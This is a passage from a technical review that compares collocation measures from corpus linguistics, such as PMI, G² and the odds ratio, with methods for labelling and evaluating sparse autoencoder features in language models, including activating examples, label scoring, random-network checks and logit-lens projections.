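Damani compared rankings from 1.24 billion words of Wikipedia with eight sets of human judgments, mostly records of the first word people think of when they see another. The best version of PMI makes an allowance for chance and counts documents instead of occurrences, so a text that repeats a phrase fifty times counts once. On a set of 272 word pairs, the rank correlation with people was 0.38 for PMI, 0.42 with document counts alone, 0.46 with the allowance for chance alone and 0.54 with both. On the largest set, of 83,713 pairs, the correlation rose only from 0.22 to 0.27, and on one small set it didn't improve at all.

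Hoeffding's limit on chance co-occurrences is very loose when the words are rare. "Powerful computers" occurs 10 times against 0.06 expected, but at δ = 0.05 it scores −1.9, because the formula allows for about 37 chance occurrences. That allowance is nearly the same for most collocates of "powerful", so the list is ordered almost entirely by frequency. Damani tuned δ on the data, and a higher δ reduces the allowance.

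In G², the term for the pair's own cell is 2 × O × ln(O / E), which is the observed count times PMI, apart from a constant. Manning and Schütze mention practical applications that also multiply PMI by the count. Weighting by the count moves frequent pairs up the list and so overcomes the ceiling, but G² reduces noise less than its reputation suggests. One of the accidental pairs in the random corpus has a G² of about 25, well over the strict threshold of 7.88, because that threshold is meant for a single test and the corpus has 100 million chances to exceed it. Accidental pairs leave the top of a G² list only because frequent pairs score in the hundreds or thousands.

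### Testing the scores

Bestgen tested how well each score separates real associations from chance ones. He shuffled a 5.5-million-token corpus of British conversation 20 million times and counted the shuffles in which each two-word sequence appeared at least as often as in the original. Of the 96,881 sequences that occur three times or more, 27,063 were too frequent to be explained by chance, after a correction for the number of tests. He then graded each score on how well it ranked those 27,063 above the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order gets 0.28. A simplified G² reached 0.99, PMI³ 0.95, t 0.93, PMI 0.76 and plain frequency 0.59. A significance score was likely to do best, since a significance test determined which associations counted as real, and Bestgen warns that the exercise can't replace a comparison with human judgment.

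Evert and Krenn (2001), in *Methods for the Qualitative Evaluation of Lexical Association Measures*, compared the rankings that different association scores produce. Earlier researchers had usually checked only the top 50 or 100 pairs on each list by hand, so their results depended heavily on chance and didn't show how many collocations a score missed. Evert and Krenn had people judge every candidate above a low threshold, so they could evaluate each ranking from top to bottom.

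One set of candidates consisted of 4,652 adjective-noun pairs that occur at least twice in German law texts. Two annotators marked the typical combinations, such as "üble Nachrede" (slander), and a pair counted as a collocation if either of them accepted it. By this standard, 15.8% of the pairs were collocations, so a random ranking would have the same percentage among its top pairs on average.

| Ranking by | Collocations in the top 100 | Collocations in the top 500 |
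|---|---|---|
| G² | 65% | 42.8% |
| t | 57% | 42.0% |
| Plain frequency | 51% | 41.2% |
| Chi-square | 36% | 34.0% |
| PMI | 23% | 23.0% |

The other set had 14,654 combinations of a preposition, a noun and a verb, such as "zur Verfügung stellen" (to make available). They came from 8 million words of a newspaper, and each occurred at least three times. Only 6.4% were collocations. On this set, t did best, and plain frequency did at least as well as G².

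Frequency came last in Bestgen's test but did well in Evert and Krenn's, probably in large part because the candidate pairs differed. Evert and Krenn had already restricted theirs by grammar, which keeps out pairs like "of the", and an adjective and noun that often occur together are quite likely to form a set phrase.

Evert and Krenn expected PMI to catch up with the other scores once they looked only at frequent candidates, but it didn't. They argue that PMI does poorly because it ranks many rare candidates highly, and rare candidates are less often collocations than frequent ones. For rare candidates, the choice of score hardly mattered. Among the 10,165 least frequent combinations in the newspaper set, no score did significantly better than picking at random. The scores did better on the rarer adjective-noun pairs, with up to three times as many collocations near the top as a random choice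 would give. These results count against the common belief that G² is especially good with low-frequency data.

Evert and Krenn also estimated how many collocations frequency thresholds exclude. In the full data, 58% of the adjective-noun pairs and 80% of the newspaper combinations occurred just once. Random samples of the excluded candidates contained 31 collocations among 965 adjective-noun pairs and 6 among 983 newspaper combinations. Collocations were therefore rare among the excluded candidates, but the newspaper threshold had excluded 279,880 combinations, which could contain as many as 4,200 collocations, more than four times the 939 above the threshold. Evert and Krenn still defend the thresholds because none of the scores could pick out those collocations.

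### Association or frequency?

Gries (2022), in *What do (some of) our association measures measure (most)?*, argues for another explanation of why G² and t do well in such tests: they mostly re-measure frequency. He took the nouns that directly follow "fast", "quick", "rapid" and "swift" in the BNC and fitted curves to see how well one quantity predicts another. The logarithm of the co-occurrence count alone explained 93% to 98% of the variation in G², while the log odds ratio, his measure of association, explained 3% to 6%. The gap was even larger for t. PMI hardly varied with the co-occurrence count and followed the log odds ratio almost exactly.

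"Sealynx", "chargers" and "roads" all have a G² of 42 to 45 as collocates of "fast", although "sealynx" is a rare word with the strongest association of any noun on the list and "roads" is a common word with a much weaker one. A second example compares speeches from the 2016 US election. The word "hillaryclinton", from a web address, occurs 26 times in Hillary Clinton's speeches and never in Donald Trump's. "About" occurs 579 times in hers and 1,386 times in his, which is somewhat more often than expected in hers because his speeches make up most of the corpus. The two words have almost the same G², 81.6 and 81.7, but their odds ratios are 201.5 and 1.6. (The 201.5 depends on smoothing. Gries adds ½ to each cell to avoid dividing by zero, and adding 1 would give about 103.)

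Gries also disputes the common claim that PMI ranks infrequent collocations highly. In his data, pairs with a PMI of 6 or more were on average more frequent than the rest. Rare words can still reach the top of the list, because he measured the frequency of the pair, while the maximum possible PMI depends on the frequencies of the separate words. A pair that occurs once can have a very high PMI if the collocate is rare and a low one if it is common, so across a whole list a pair's count does little to predict its PMI.

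He recommends reporting frequency and association as two numbers, with a score such as the log odds ratio or PMI for association. Linguists can then find pairs that are rare but strongly associated, which G² tends to hide, and can tell whether frequency or association explains a result, such as how quickly people read a phrase. He rejects PMI² and PMI³ because they mix frequency back into a score that was nearly free of it. He accepts that a mixed score may be good enough for a dictionary-maker who just wants a useful list.

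Reporting the count beside the association score lets readers see when the count is small, but it doesn't make the score reliable in those cases. The odds ratio is about 31,000 for "powerful cudgels" and 220 for "most powerful", so it has the same weakness as PMI.

To check the odds ratio, Gries built a score that holds the two words' frequencies fixed and measures where their observed co-occurrence count falls between the lowest and highest possible counts. "Rapid" occurs 2,706 times in the BNC and "spread" 1,690 times as a noun, so they could occur together at most 1,690 times. They occur together 16 times, which gives a score of 16 / 1,690, or 0.009. The score always equals the observed count divided by the count of the rarer word. Gries found that it agrees almost perfectly with the log odds ratio for the collocates of "fast". Any word whose only occurrence is next to the node gets the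 maximum score of 1.

Gries suggests placing PMI within its possible range in the same way. "Quick advance" occurs once and has a PMI of 3.37, while "quick time" occurs 19 times and has a PMI of 2.21. Within their ranges, they score 0.23 and 0.51, so the order reverses. But the expected count cancels out of this calculation, leaving only the pair's count and the rarer word's count. The rarer word is "quick" in both pairs, so the order reverses only because "quick time" occurs more often. Rescaled this way, PMI measures co-occurrence frequency, which is what Gries criticizes G² for doing.

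In a published reply, *How can we communicate (visually) what we (usually) mean by collocation and keyness?*, Jeaco (2023) objects that both the odds ratio and Gries's new score depend strongly on a frequency other than the pair's own, and doubts that Gries's warnings apply to many kinds of corpus research. The new score's formula supports at least part of this objection, since its denominator is the rarer word's frequency. Gries is right that G² conceals a difference like the one between "sealynx" and "roads", but a score can be independent of how often a pair occurs and still depend heavily on how common its words are.

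Bestgen suggests applying the two kinds of score in turn, using the simplified G² to remove pairs that chance could explain and then ranking the rest by another score. He adds that someone should first test whether this improves results in practice. The filter would remove many accidental pairs, but if the second score is PMI, its ceiling will still favour rare words among the remaining pairs.

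## What do a feature's activating examples show, and what do they miss?

A feature may be active on many thousands of tokens, so the person or model labeling it sees only a small selection of its activating examples. The label depends heavily on how researchers choose those examples.

### From corpus to label

Bricken and colleagues recorded the values of their features on 100 million tokens, taking ten from each stretch of text. For each feature, they divided the range from zero to its highest value into equal intervals and showed their explainer model, Claude 2, 49 short passages. Ten came from the top interval, two from each of the twelve other intervals, and five from anywhere in the text. The last ten contained the tokens that activate the feature most, but in other contexts. For a feature that responds to "the" in writing about machine learning, for example, these passages would have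 "the" in writing about other subjects. Claude based its labels on the passages and on the tokens with the highest and lowest logit effects.

Claude then used each label to predict the feature's value on every token of sixty new nine-token passages. The label's score is the rank correlation between these 540 predictions and the true values.

This kind of scoring is expensive. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, published two cheaper tests. In "detection", a model uses the label to pick out whole passages in which the feature is active. In "fuzzing", the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marks are in the right places. EleutherAI estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with its methods, compared with about $200,000 with earlier ones.

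### Reading only the strongest examples

Linguists face the same problem with concordance lines. A common word has more of them than anyone can read. A random sample gives a fair picture of the word's use, but the first screenful of a sorted list doesn't. If the lines for "strong" are sorted alphabetically by the next word, a reader might see only "strong acid", "strong advocate" and "strong ale". Keeping only the passages with a feature's highest activations also takes the top of a sorted list, and the list is sorted by activation, which is what the feature's label should explain.

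One of Bricken and colleagues' features responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data and 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Arabic script makes up 98% of the tokens where the feature's value is above 5, but only 25% of those where it is barely active. Someone who saw only the strongest examples would think that the feature responds to almost nothing else. Single neurons can mislead readers more, because many seem to have one meaning in their top examples but have several in weaker ones.

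EleutherAI found that labels for GPT-2 features were too narrow when written from only the passages that activated the feature most strongly, and that they scored worse than labels written from passages across the whole range of activation strengths. The scoring passages also came from the whole range, which gave the broader labels an advantage.

In Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model, a feature's effect on the logits is roughly proportional to its activation, so strong activations matter most for what the model writes. This is a reason to look mainly at the strongest examples, but a label based on them may describe them well and still be a poor guide to when the feature is active.

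### "Court" and "estoppel"

A word can look like a good label for a feature without being one. For example, in an invented corpus of a million tokens, a feature is active on 1,000 of them. "Court" occurs 2,000 times, and the feature is active on 300 of those occurrences. "Estoppel", a legal rule that stops people from contradicting what they said earlier, occurs three times, and the feature is active every time.

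| | court | estoppel |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 2,000 | 3 |
| Occurrences with the feature active | 300 | 3 |
| Number expected by chance | 2 | 0.003 |
| PMI | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| G² | 2,557 | 41 |
| Share of the word's occurrences that are active | 15% | 100% |
| Share of the feature's active tokens | 30% | 0.3% |

PMI ranks "estoppel" first, as it did "powerful cudgels", and G² ranks "court" first, as it did "most powerful". The last two rows show how well each word would work as a label. EleutherAI treats a label as a classifier, a rule for predicting whether the feature is active. A label's precision is the share of its matches on which the feature is active, and its recall is the share of the feature's active tokens that it matches. "Estoppel" has perfect precision but almost no recall, while "court" has better recall but low precision, perhaps because it also matches tennis courts and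 royal courts.

For a single feature, ranking words by PMI is the same as ranking them by precision. PMI is the logarithm of precision divided by the feature's own base rate, which is the same for every word (here one token in 1,000). Ranking words by how many of their occurrences are active is the same as ranking them by recall. (Precision and recall are also very close to the two directions of Delta P.)

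The strongest examples could easily overrepresent "estoppel". If its three occurrences had the highest activation values, they would fill three of the top ten places, whereas a random sample of ten active tokens would contain "estoppel" only about 3% of the time and "court" three times on average. A good label would have to cover more than either word. If "words in accounts of lawsuits" matched 1,200 tokens and the feature were active on 900 of them, the label's precision would be 75% and its recall 90%.

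EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that is active on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" is too broad, so it has high recall but low precision, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow and has the reverse problem.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from the feature instead of the label. They define "specificity" as how reliably the concept is present when the feature is active, which corresponds to the label's recall. They define "sensitivity" as how reliably the feature is active when the concept is present, which corresponds to the label's precision. They measured specificity for four features of Claude 3 Sonnet by having another model rate about 1,000 activations of each, and the strongest activations all fitted the labels. Sensitivity was harder to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of text about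 the concept. As a basic check, they used the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, and the bridge feature was the most active feature each time.

### How a poor label gets a good score

EleutherAI's detection test uses fifty passages in which the feature is active and twenty random ones in which it isn't. If each passage were a single token from the invented corpus, the label "court" would match about 15 of the fifty active tokens. "Court" makes up only 1,700 of the corpus's 999,000 inactive tokens, so the label would match an average of 0.03 of the twenty random ones. Its precision would be over 99% in the test, compared with 15% in the corpus. The difference arises because precision depends on how often the feature is active, which is on five in seven test tokens but only one in 1,000 corpus tokens.

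EleutherAI acknowledges that random counterexamples are a weak test of precision, especially for rare and specific features. Harder counterexamples help, and a third of Bricken and colleagues' sixty test passages provide them by showing the feature's strongest tokens out of context, as with "court" in an article about tennis. They also tried weighting the passages to restore the true proportions, but this put nearly all the weight on random passages, where the features are hardly ever active. Many features' scores dropped close to zero, and a label could do well by predicting zero almost everywhere.

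Another approach is to write new text from the label and see whether it activates the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues have a model write five sentences that should activate the feature and five unrelated ones. They take the feature's highest value in each sentence, and the label passes if the average is higher for the first five. This test is lenient, because one activating sentence in the first five is normally enough to pass. If each of those five sentences used "court" once, in the same mix of senses as the invented corpus, at least one would activate the feature 56% of the time. Yet for 1,080 SAE features from three models, Neuronpedia's labels passed only 46% of the time. Some of the failures may be due to badly chosen sentences, but a label isn't much use for predicting when a feature is active if none of the five sentences written from it activate the feature.

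### One neuron, three meanings

The choice of corpus can change a feature's label as much as the choice of passages can. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied neurons in the last layer of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The questions from the website Quora that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of a song. The top sentences from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, while those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or a briefcase.

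Each of the three lists suggests a clear label, but no two labels agree. Across four datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were those that activated a neuron most or were drawn at random. Both annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and 14% of the random sets. But they also saw a pattern in 82% of the sets from random directions, which there is no reason to expect to mean anything in particular.

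The way BERT arranges sentences may explain this. Sentences with similar meanings have similar internal states, so the ten furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a theme. Each dataset occupies its own region, so the top ten are a different group of neighbours in each. Some directions seem to have a more general meaning. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's value in all four datasets, which would almost never happen by chance. In any single dataset, this was true of 23% to 30% of pairs.

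These percentages come from an older model and from states that represent whole sentences, so they may not apply to SAE features. Still, the result for random directions suggests that a clear theme in the top ten examples isn't enough to show that a feature has a meaning.

### What dispersion would add

Dispersion would show whether the 300 active uses of "court" came from 150 documents or from one long judgment, and whether the three uses of "estoppel" came from three writers or one. Bricken and colleagues allow at most ten tokens per stretch of text, so no single stretch can fill a large share of the examples. This is a partial safeguard, because several stretches may come from the same document.

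Bolukbasi and colleagues' Quora data show that the same sentence can be a top example for many neurons. The top-ten lists for BERT's 768 neurons have 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different sentences fill them. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is in 56 of the lists, which someone using it to label one neuron would want to know. The 1% of sentences that lie furthest from the others take up 48% of all places, though the misleading patterns remained when the researchers removed these sentences.

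Researchers would need to measure the dispersion of the label's correct matches across documents or whole datasets, not just the dispersion of the feature's activity. Neuron 221 has strong examples in every dataset, so its activity might look evenly spread even though the song questions occur in only one.

### Good labels for random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high label scores require a network that has learned anything. They replaced the weights of the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on the original and random versions, had a model label 100 features from each SAE, and scored the labels by fuzzing.

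In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, but in the smaller ones the random versions did relatively worse. As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token, so that the same word never produced the same input twice, and scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests that random networks do so well because they still give the same word a similar state each time. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "small" or "tasks", and such features are easy to label. In one random network, the three strongest examples for a feature mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions, and Tony Stark. Anyone reading these as concordance lines would have labelled the feature "Stark", but the explainer model's label begins "Nouns representing individuals or entities possessing or having authority over something".

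Heap and colleagues also measured how widely each feature's activity spread across different tokens. In the trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, and some features had both a wide spread and a label that scored well. In the random models, the features whose labels scored well tended to be active on one or a few tokens. The researchers leave open whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones, and claim only that average label scores don't show it.

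Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar in their one-layer model. After they shuffled its weights, the median label score was higher than for the real model, because more of the features responded to a single token. Human ratings and a test based on output tokens both favoured the real model. Heap and colleagues cite this work as showing that the scores can be used to tell the two models apart, but its appendix reports the opposite for automated scores based on activations.

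Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the SAE. In a single run, label scores were 0.87 for these SAEs and 0.90 for fully trained ones. One version keeps each feature's direction near a random starting point but lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, so that version can still learn a good deal.

Some scores do pass such checks, at least for images. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) introduces several for SAEs trained on an image model. One of them, TAPAScore, drops to near zero when untrained SAEs or random activations replace the trained SAEs.

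### Why single tokens get so many features

Features for single tokens are common in trained models too. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public SAE for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common token pairs. The first 21 features they examined included ones for "Pier", "told" and "example".

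They attribute this to word frequencies. An SAE has to reconstruct internal states that depend strongly on the latest one or two tokens, and some short sequences occur millions of times more often than others. The SAE can therefore reduce its error most by devoting features to common tokens. PMI has the opposite bias, toward rare words.

Their remedy is to add a table with one vector for each token in the vocabulary:

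**x** ≈ **b** + Σ f_i(**x**) **d**_i + **w**_t

Here **w**_t is the table's entry for the current token *t*. It starts as the state the model produces for that token with no other text before it, so the features mainly have to account for what the context adds. With the table, fewer than 5% of features were active on any single token presented alone. In blind ratings of twenty features per SAE, average complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale for one type of SAE, though Dooms and Wilhelm call these ratings preliminary.

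A label such as "the word 'told'" can have high precision and high recall but still give little information about what the model does with the word.

Frequency also affects which features an SAE learns. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others. Three of the four SAE types they tried recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them among the most frequent, and the fourth recovered 43%. Templeton and colleagues found the same tendency in a real model. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but their largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. Activating examples can't reveal missing features, because a missing feature has no examples.

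### Features with no examples

Researchers call a feature "dead" if it is never active on the text they run through the model. In a sample of ten million tokens, Templeton and colleagues found that 2% of the features in their smallest SAE were dead, and 65% in their largest. But a zero count in a finite corpus doesn't prove much. Even "strong tea" was missing from the *New York Times* corpus. Neuronpedia's samples can be as small as 3.2 million tokens, and a feature that is active once in ten million tokens would be missing from about 73% of samples that size.

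Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried to activate such features in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. They sampled 1,850 that Neuronpedia listed as dead. For each one, they took the tokens that it most promotes or suppresses in the output and combined them at random into 1,450 short prompts. They added 150 sentences that a language model wrote from labels based on those tokens. At least one prompt activated 62% of the features from the residual stream, the model's running internal state, but only 9.1% of those from its MLP layers, the layers that contain its neurons. (The counts behind these percentages, 491 and 85, imply a total of about 1,726 features, not 1,850.)

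The high figure shows that many "dead" features can be active, but not that they respond to anything people write. In 73% of the successful cases, the prompt was a single token after the marker that opens a text. The written sentences accounted for only 12%. With so many odd prompts per feature, tokens chosen without looking at the output side might also have produced some of the successes. A more convincing case is a feature whose top output tokens all relate to games and players, which was activated by a line about player agency, choices and "branching narratives".

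## What do a feature's logit effects show, and how faithful are they?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues activated "dead" features using output tokens from two procedures. Vocabulary projection calculates a list of tokens from the model's weights, while token change produces a list by altering the feature as the model runs and measuring the effect. Both lists are meant to show which tokens a feature promotes, but they rest on different assumptions and can differ.

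### Two ways to get a list

Vocabulary projection takes the feature's decoder vector **d**, applies the model's final normalisation to it and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix:

scores = W_U × Norm(**d**)

Projection adapts the logit lens, which the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist published in 2020. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding matrix directly to the state at an intermediate layer, to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Projection does the same to one feature's direction instead of the whole state.

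To measure token change, Gur-Arieh and colleagues run the model on 32 random 32-token passages from the Pile, a large text dataset. They run it again with the feature set to a high value, then average each token's change in logit over all positions. They give the explainer model the twenty tokens whose logits rise most and the twenty whose logits fall most.

Projection assumes that later layers don't alter the feature's contribution, and that normalising the feature alone is close enough to normalising the whole state. Token change makes neither assumption, but it requires choosing a value for the feature and the passages to use. The feature may never reach a high value in ordinary text, and it would normally be inactive at most of the random positions.

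Gur-Arieh and colleagues call projection correlative and token change causal. "Correlative" is a slightly odd word for projection, since it uses no data that could be correlated. Apart from the normalisation, projection exactly calculates one part of the feature's effect, but we don't know how large that part is.

The normalisation matters even in the toy model with "war", "deal" and "tea", where the state was (2, 1) and the feature added (0, 1). Suppose the model now divides each state by its root mean square (the square root of the average of its squared numbers) before calculating the logits, much as Gemma-2 does.

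| Token | Projected score | Logit before | Logit after | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| war | 2.83 | 2.53 | 3.00 | +0.47 |
| tea | 1.41 | −0.63 | 0 | +0.63 |
| deal | 0.71 | 2.85 | 2.50 | −0.35 |

Projection puts "war" first and gives "deal" a positive score, but "tea" gains the most and "deal" falls. The feature makes the state longer, so the normalisation shrinks everything that was already there. If the state **h** has root mean square s before the feature acts and s′ afterwards, the logit of a token with row **w** changes by

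**d**·**w** / s′ + **h**·**w** × (1/s′ − 1/s)

Projection captures only the first term. The second depends on **h**, and therefore on the text. A single feature is usually a much smaller part of a real model's state than it is here, so the second term is smaller too, but no list calculated from the feature alone can include it.

### The shape of the whole distribution

A list of fifty tokens leaves out nearly all of a feature's scores, since every token in the vocabulary has one. In *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, Bloom and Lin (2024) examined all the scores for features from layer 8 of GPT-2 small. Most features' scores formed roughly a bell curve with a few outliers, and the outlying tokens often shared a theme. Because some features did not fit this pattern, they sorted features by standard deviation, which measures spread; skewness, which is positive when the longer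 tail is on the high side; and kurtosis, which measures how heavy the tails are.

| Type of feature | Shape of the scores | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | High skewness, moderate spread | Raises a class of tokens, such as digits or one form of the verb |
| Suppression | Negative skewness, low kurtosis | Lowers a class of tokens |
| Partition | Wide spread, often with two humps | Raises about half the vocabulary and lowers the rest |
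| Local context | High kurtosis, small spread | Raises a few tokens, such as closing brackets |

Top-token lists describe partition features worst. Neuronpedia's page for feature 4467 gives no obvious clue to what the feature does. When Bloom and Lin split the histogram of logit effects by whether a token begins with a space, they saw that the feature raises the logits of tokens that don't. About a third of the vocabulary has no leading space, so ten or fifty examples can look like a random assortment.

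To find such classes, they borrowed a test from bioinformatics. It takes a predefined set of tokens, such as the 2,775 in capital letters, and goes down a feature's ranking of tokens, keeping a running total that rises at each member of the set and falls at every other token. If the total climbs early, the feature promotes the set as a whole. Linguists similarly distinguish collocation from colligation, a word's tendency to occur with a grammatical class. The top tokens of feature 89 suggested that it promoted pairs of capitals after a space, but the test indicated that it promoted capitalised tokens in general.

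The results depend on how well the token sets are defined. The highest-scoring feature promotes verbs ending in "-ing", and its apparent failures included "Viking" and "String", which the token-sorting software had misclassified as verbs. Another feature scored well on the 300 most common boys' names but not on girls' names. Inspection showed that it also raised titles such as "Mr" and less common boys' names, and that the tokens it suppressed most were mostly about women. Bloom and Lin didn't set a significance threshold or count how many features belong to each type. They also warn that a feature's direct contribution to the logits isn't its whole effect.

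### How many features predict tokens directly?

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, tried to count the "semantic" features in SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors inside the model, and if a few tokens dominate its hundred highest scores. One feature that passes has "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled" among its top ten. Averaged over the layers, 24.0% of features pass in Gemma-2-2B, 25.6% in Gemma-2-9B and 20.8% in Llama-3.1-8B.

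The figure of about a quarter depends heavily on the cut-offs. None of the three measures has a natural dividing line, so Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Half of that layer's features therefore pass each test, and if the measures were unrelated, one in eight would pass all three. With the cut-offs at the 25th percentile, about 50% of Gemma's features and 33% of Llama's count as semantic. At the 75th percentile, the shares fall to 10% and 7%.

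The pattern across layers is much less sensitive. In Llama, almost no early features pass, but more than half of those in the last layer do. In both Gemma models, the share is high in the first and last layers and low in between. Liu and Deng attribute the difference to Llama having one table of weights for reading tokens in and another for scoring them at the end, while Gemma uses the same table for both. When they multiplied the *encoder* weights of Llama's features by its input table, they found many coherent lists in the early layers. So in a model with a shared table, such as GPT-2 small, a coherent list for an early feature may describe the token the model has just read rather than the one it will predict next.

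Liu and Deng then removed semantic features from the two larger models, up to 100 per layer, each on the passage where it is most active. The logit of the feature's top token changed by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. When they instead removed a non-semantic feature of about the same size that was active at the same position, the same logit changed by only 0.02 to 0.13. This comparison favours the semantic feature, because the token came from its own list. But the shift in the whole output distribution doesn't depend on that token, and the median shift was also about twenty times as large or more for semantic features in every layer they tested.

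The lists therefore identify features that influence the next token, at least in the one passage where each is strongest. Liu and Deng measured only the size of the logit change, so their test doesn't show whether removing a feature lowered the logit of the token it supposedly promotes. They also normalise each feature separately, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues do. They found that omitting this normalisation hardly changes how features rank in a related calculation, but they didn't compare either version with the normalisation in a running model.

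A feature without a coherent list may still affect the output by influencing attention, without promoting any particular token. Each layer of a model has several attention heads, which separately move information from one position in the text to another. By Liu and Deng's criterion, 54% of the features in Gemma-2-9B and 10% of those in Llama can make at least one head in the next layer focus almost entirely on a handful of other features. In at least 93% of pairs, removing such a feature changed the head's attention more than removing a matched feature did.

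### Effects that pass through later layers

What each layer adds to the state depends on the state that reaches it. A feature can therefore change the logits directly and also indirectly, by changing what later layers add. For a small change, the arithmetic is manageable. A layer turns the change **d** into **d** + J**d**, where J is the layer's Jacobian, a table of how much each number in its output moves when each number in its input moves slightly. After two layers the change is

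(I + J₂)(I + J₁)**d** = **d** + J₁**d** + J₂**d** + J₂J₁**d**

where I stands for leaving the vector as it is. The middle terms are the two layers' separate responses to the feature, and the last is the second layer's response to the first layer's response. Projection keeps only **d**. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, keep every term and then multiply by the unembedding matrix.

In the toy model without normalisation, the feature's direct effects are 2 for "war", 1 for "tea" and 0.5 for "deal". Suppose a later layer responds to any change in the second number by adding three times that change to the first. The feature's contribution grows from (0, 1) to (3, 1), and its effects become 6.5 for "deal", 5 for "war" and −2 for "tea", so "deal" moves from last under projection to first.

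Lee and colleagues tested which method best predicts the effects of steering. They set each feature to several fixed values after 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and recorded the 25 tokens that rose furthest in the model's next-token ranking. A method's score is the percentage of those 25 tokens that also appear in its own top 25.

| Model | Projection | Token change, feature set to 1 | Token change, feature set to 10 | Query Lens |
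|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 12.6 | 13.6 | 12.7 | 15.2 |
| Gemma-3-270M | 6.1 | 5.9 | 9.7 | 10.6 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 7.8 | 6.5 | 8.4 | 9.3 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.9 | 9.4 |

Query Lens ranks first in every row, though for the last two models its margin over projection is about as large as the uncertainty in either score. Its advantage is greatest for features far from the output, whose effects pass through more layers. Token change is sensitive to the value chosen, and the setting that works better for GPT-2 small works worse for the other three models.

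The scores are low for every method. A score of 15.2% means the list contains about four of the 25 tokens, and 9.3% means about two. For Gemma-3-4B with a large dictionary, Query Lens averages less than one token. Random lists would score far lower (about 0.05% for GPT-2 small), so the lists carry information, but a reader who expects steering to produce the listed tokens will usually see others.

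Token change does surprisingly badly for a method that also intervenes on the feature, perhaps partly because of how Lee and colleagues score the lists. They count how many places tokens climb in the model's ranking. A token already near the top can hardly climb, while a very improbable one can pass tens of thousands of others. The score therefore favours tokens with a low base rate, and token change, which averages changes in the logits, may not pick the same tokens.

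Lee and colleagues also had GPT-5-nano rate from 0 to 10 how well each list fits a single theme. The average rating rose from 4.9 with projection to 6.0 with Query Lens for GPT-2 small, and from 5.1 to 7.0 for Qwen. In their examples, many of projection's top tokens are word fragments, while the tokens in the Query Lens lists form a recognisable concept. This suggests that some features with messy projection lists have a clear effect on the output that depends on later layers.

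### The same feature in different contexts

Each of these methods gives a feature one list, which is right only if the feature promotes much the same tokens wherever it is active. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, using three types of SAE trained on the state after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

Hoang and colleagues take up to 64 contexts in which a feature is active, remove the feature from each, and record how every logit changes. At layer 12 the removal always subtracts the same direction, scaled by the feature's value, but the remaining layers may turn that change in a different direction in each context. To measure how consistent the effect on the logits is, they scale each set of logit changes to length one and average the similarity of every pair. An average near 1 means that the feature pushes the logits the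 same way in every context, a pattern they call a directed ray.

Hoang and colleagues chose their features from two kinds of task, those that rely on facts the model learned in training, such as which country Paris is in, and those that rely on the prompt. In a copying task, for instance, the prompt contains a string of random words followed by "enlarged" and later repeats the string, and the model has to output "enlarged". For these tasks, they kept features that were active in at least 90% of the examples.

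| Features | Number with enough data | Directed rays | Several directions, but few |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 | 14% |
| Factual, TopK SAE | 1,167 | 14 | 36% |
| Factual, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 | 30% |
| Prompt-based tasks, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 | 1% |

(The 239 count a feature again for each task in which it was selected.)

Almost no feature has one consistent effect. This is expected for the prompt-based tasks, because a feature that helps the model copy has to raise the logit of "apple" in one prompt and "car" in the next. When Hoang and colleagues removed nine of these features together, accuracy on a word-classification task fell from 100% to 18%, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 94% on average. So these features can matter for accuracy even though a short list of tokens could hardly describe what they do.

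The scarcity of directed rays among the factual features is more surprising, since one might expect a feature for France to raise "France" everywhere. Hoang and colleagues suggest that removing the feature could raise other countries after one phrasing of a prompt and other languages after a different phrasing.

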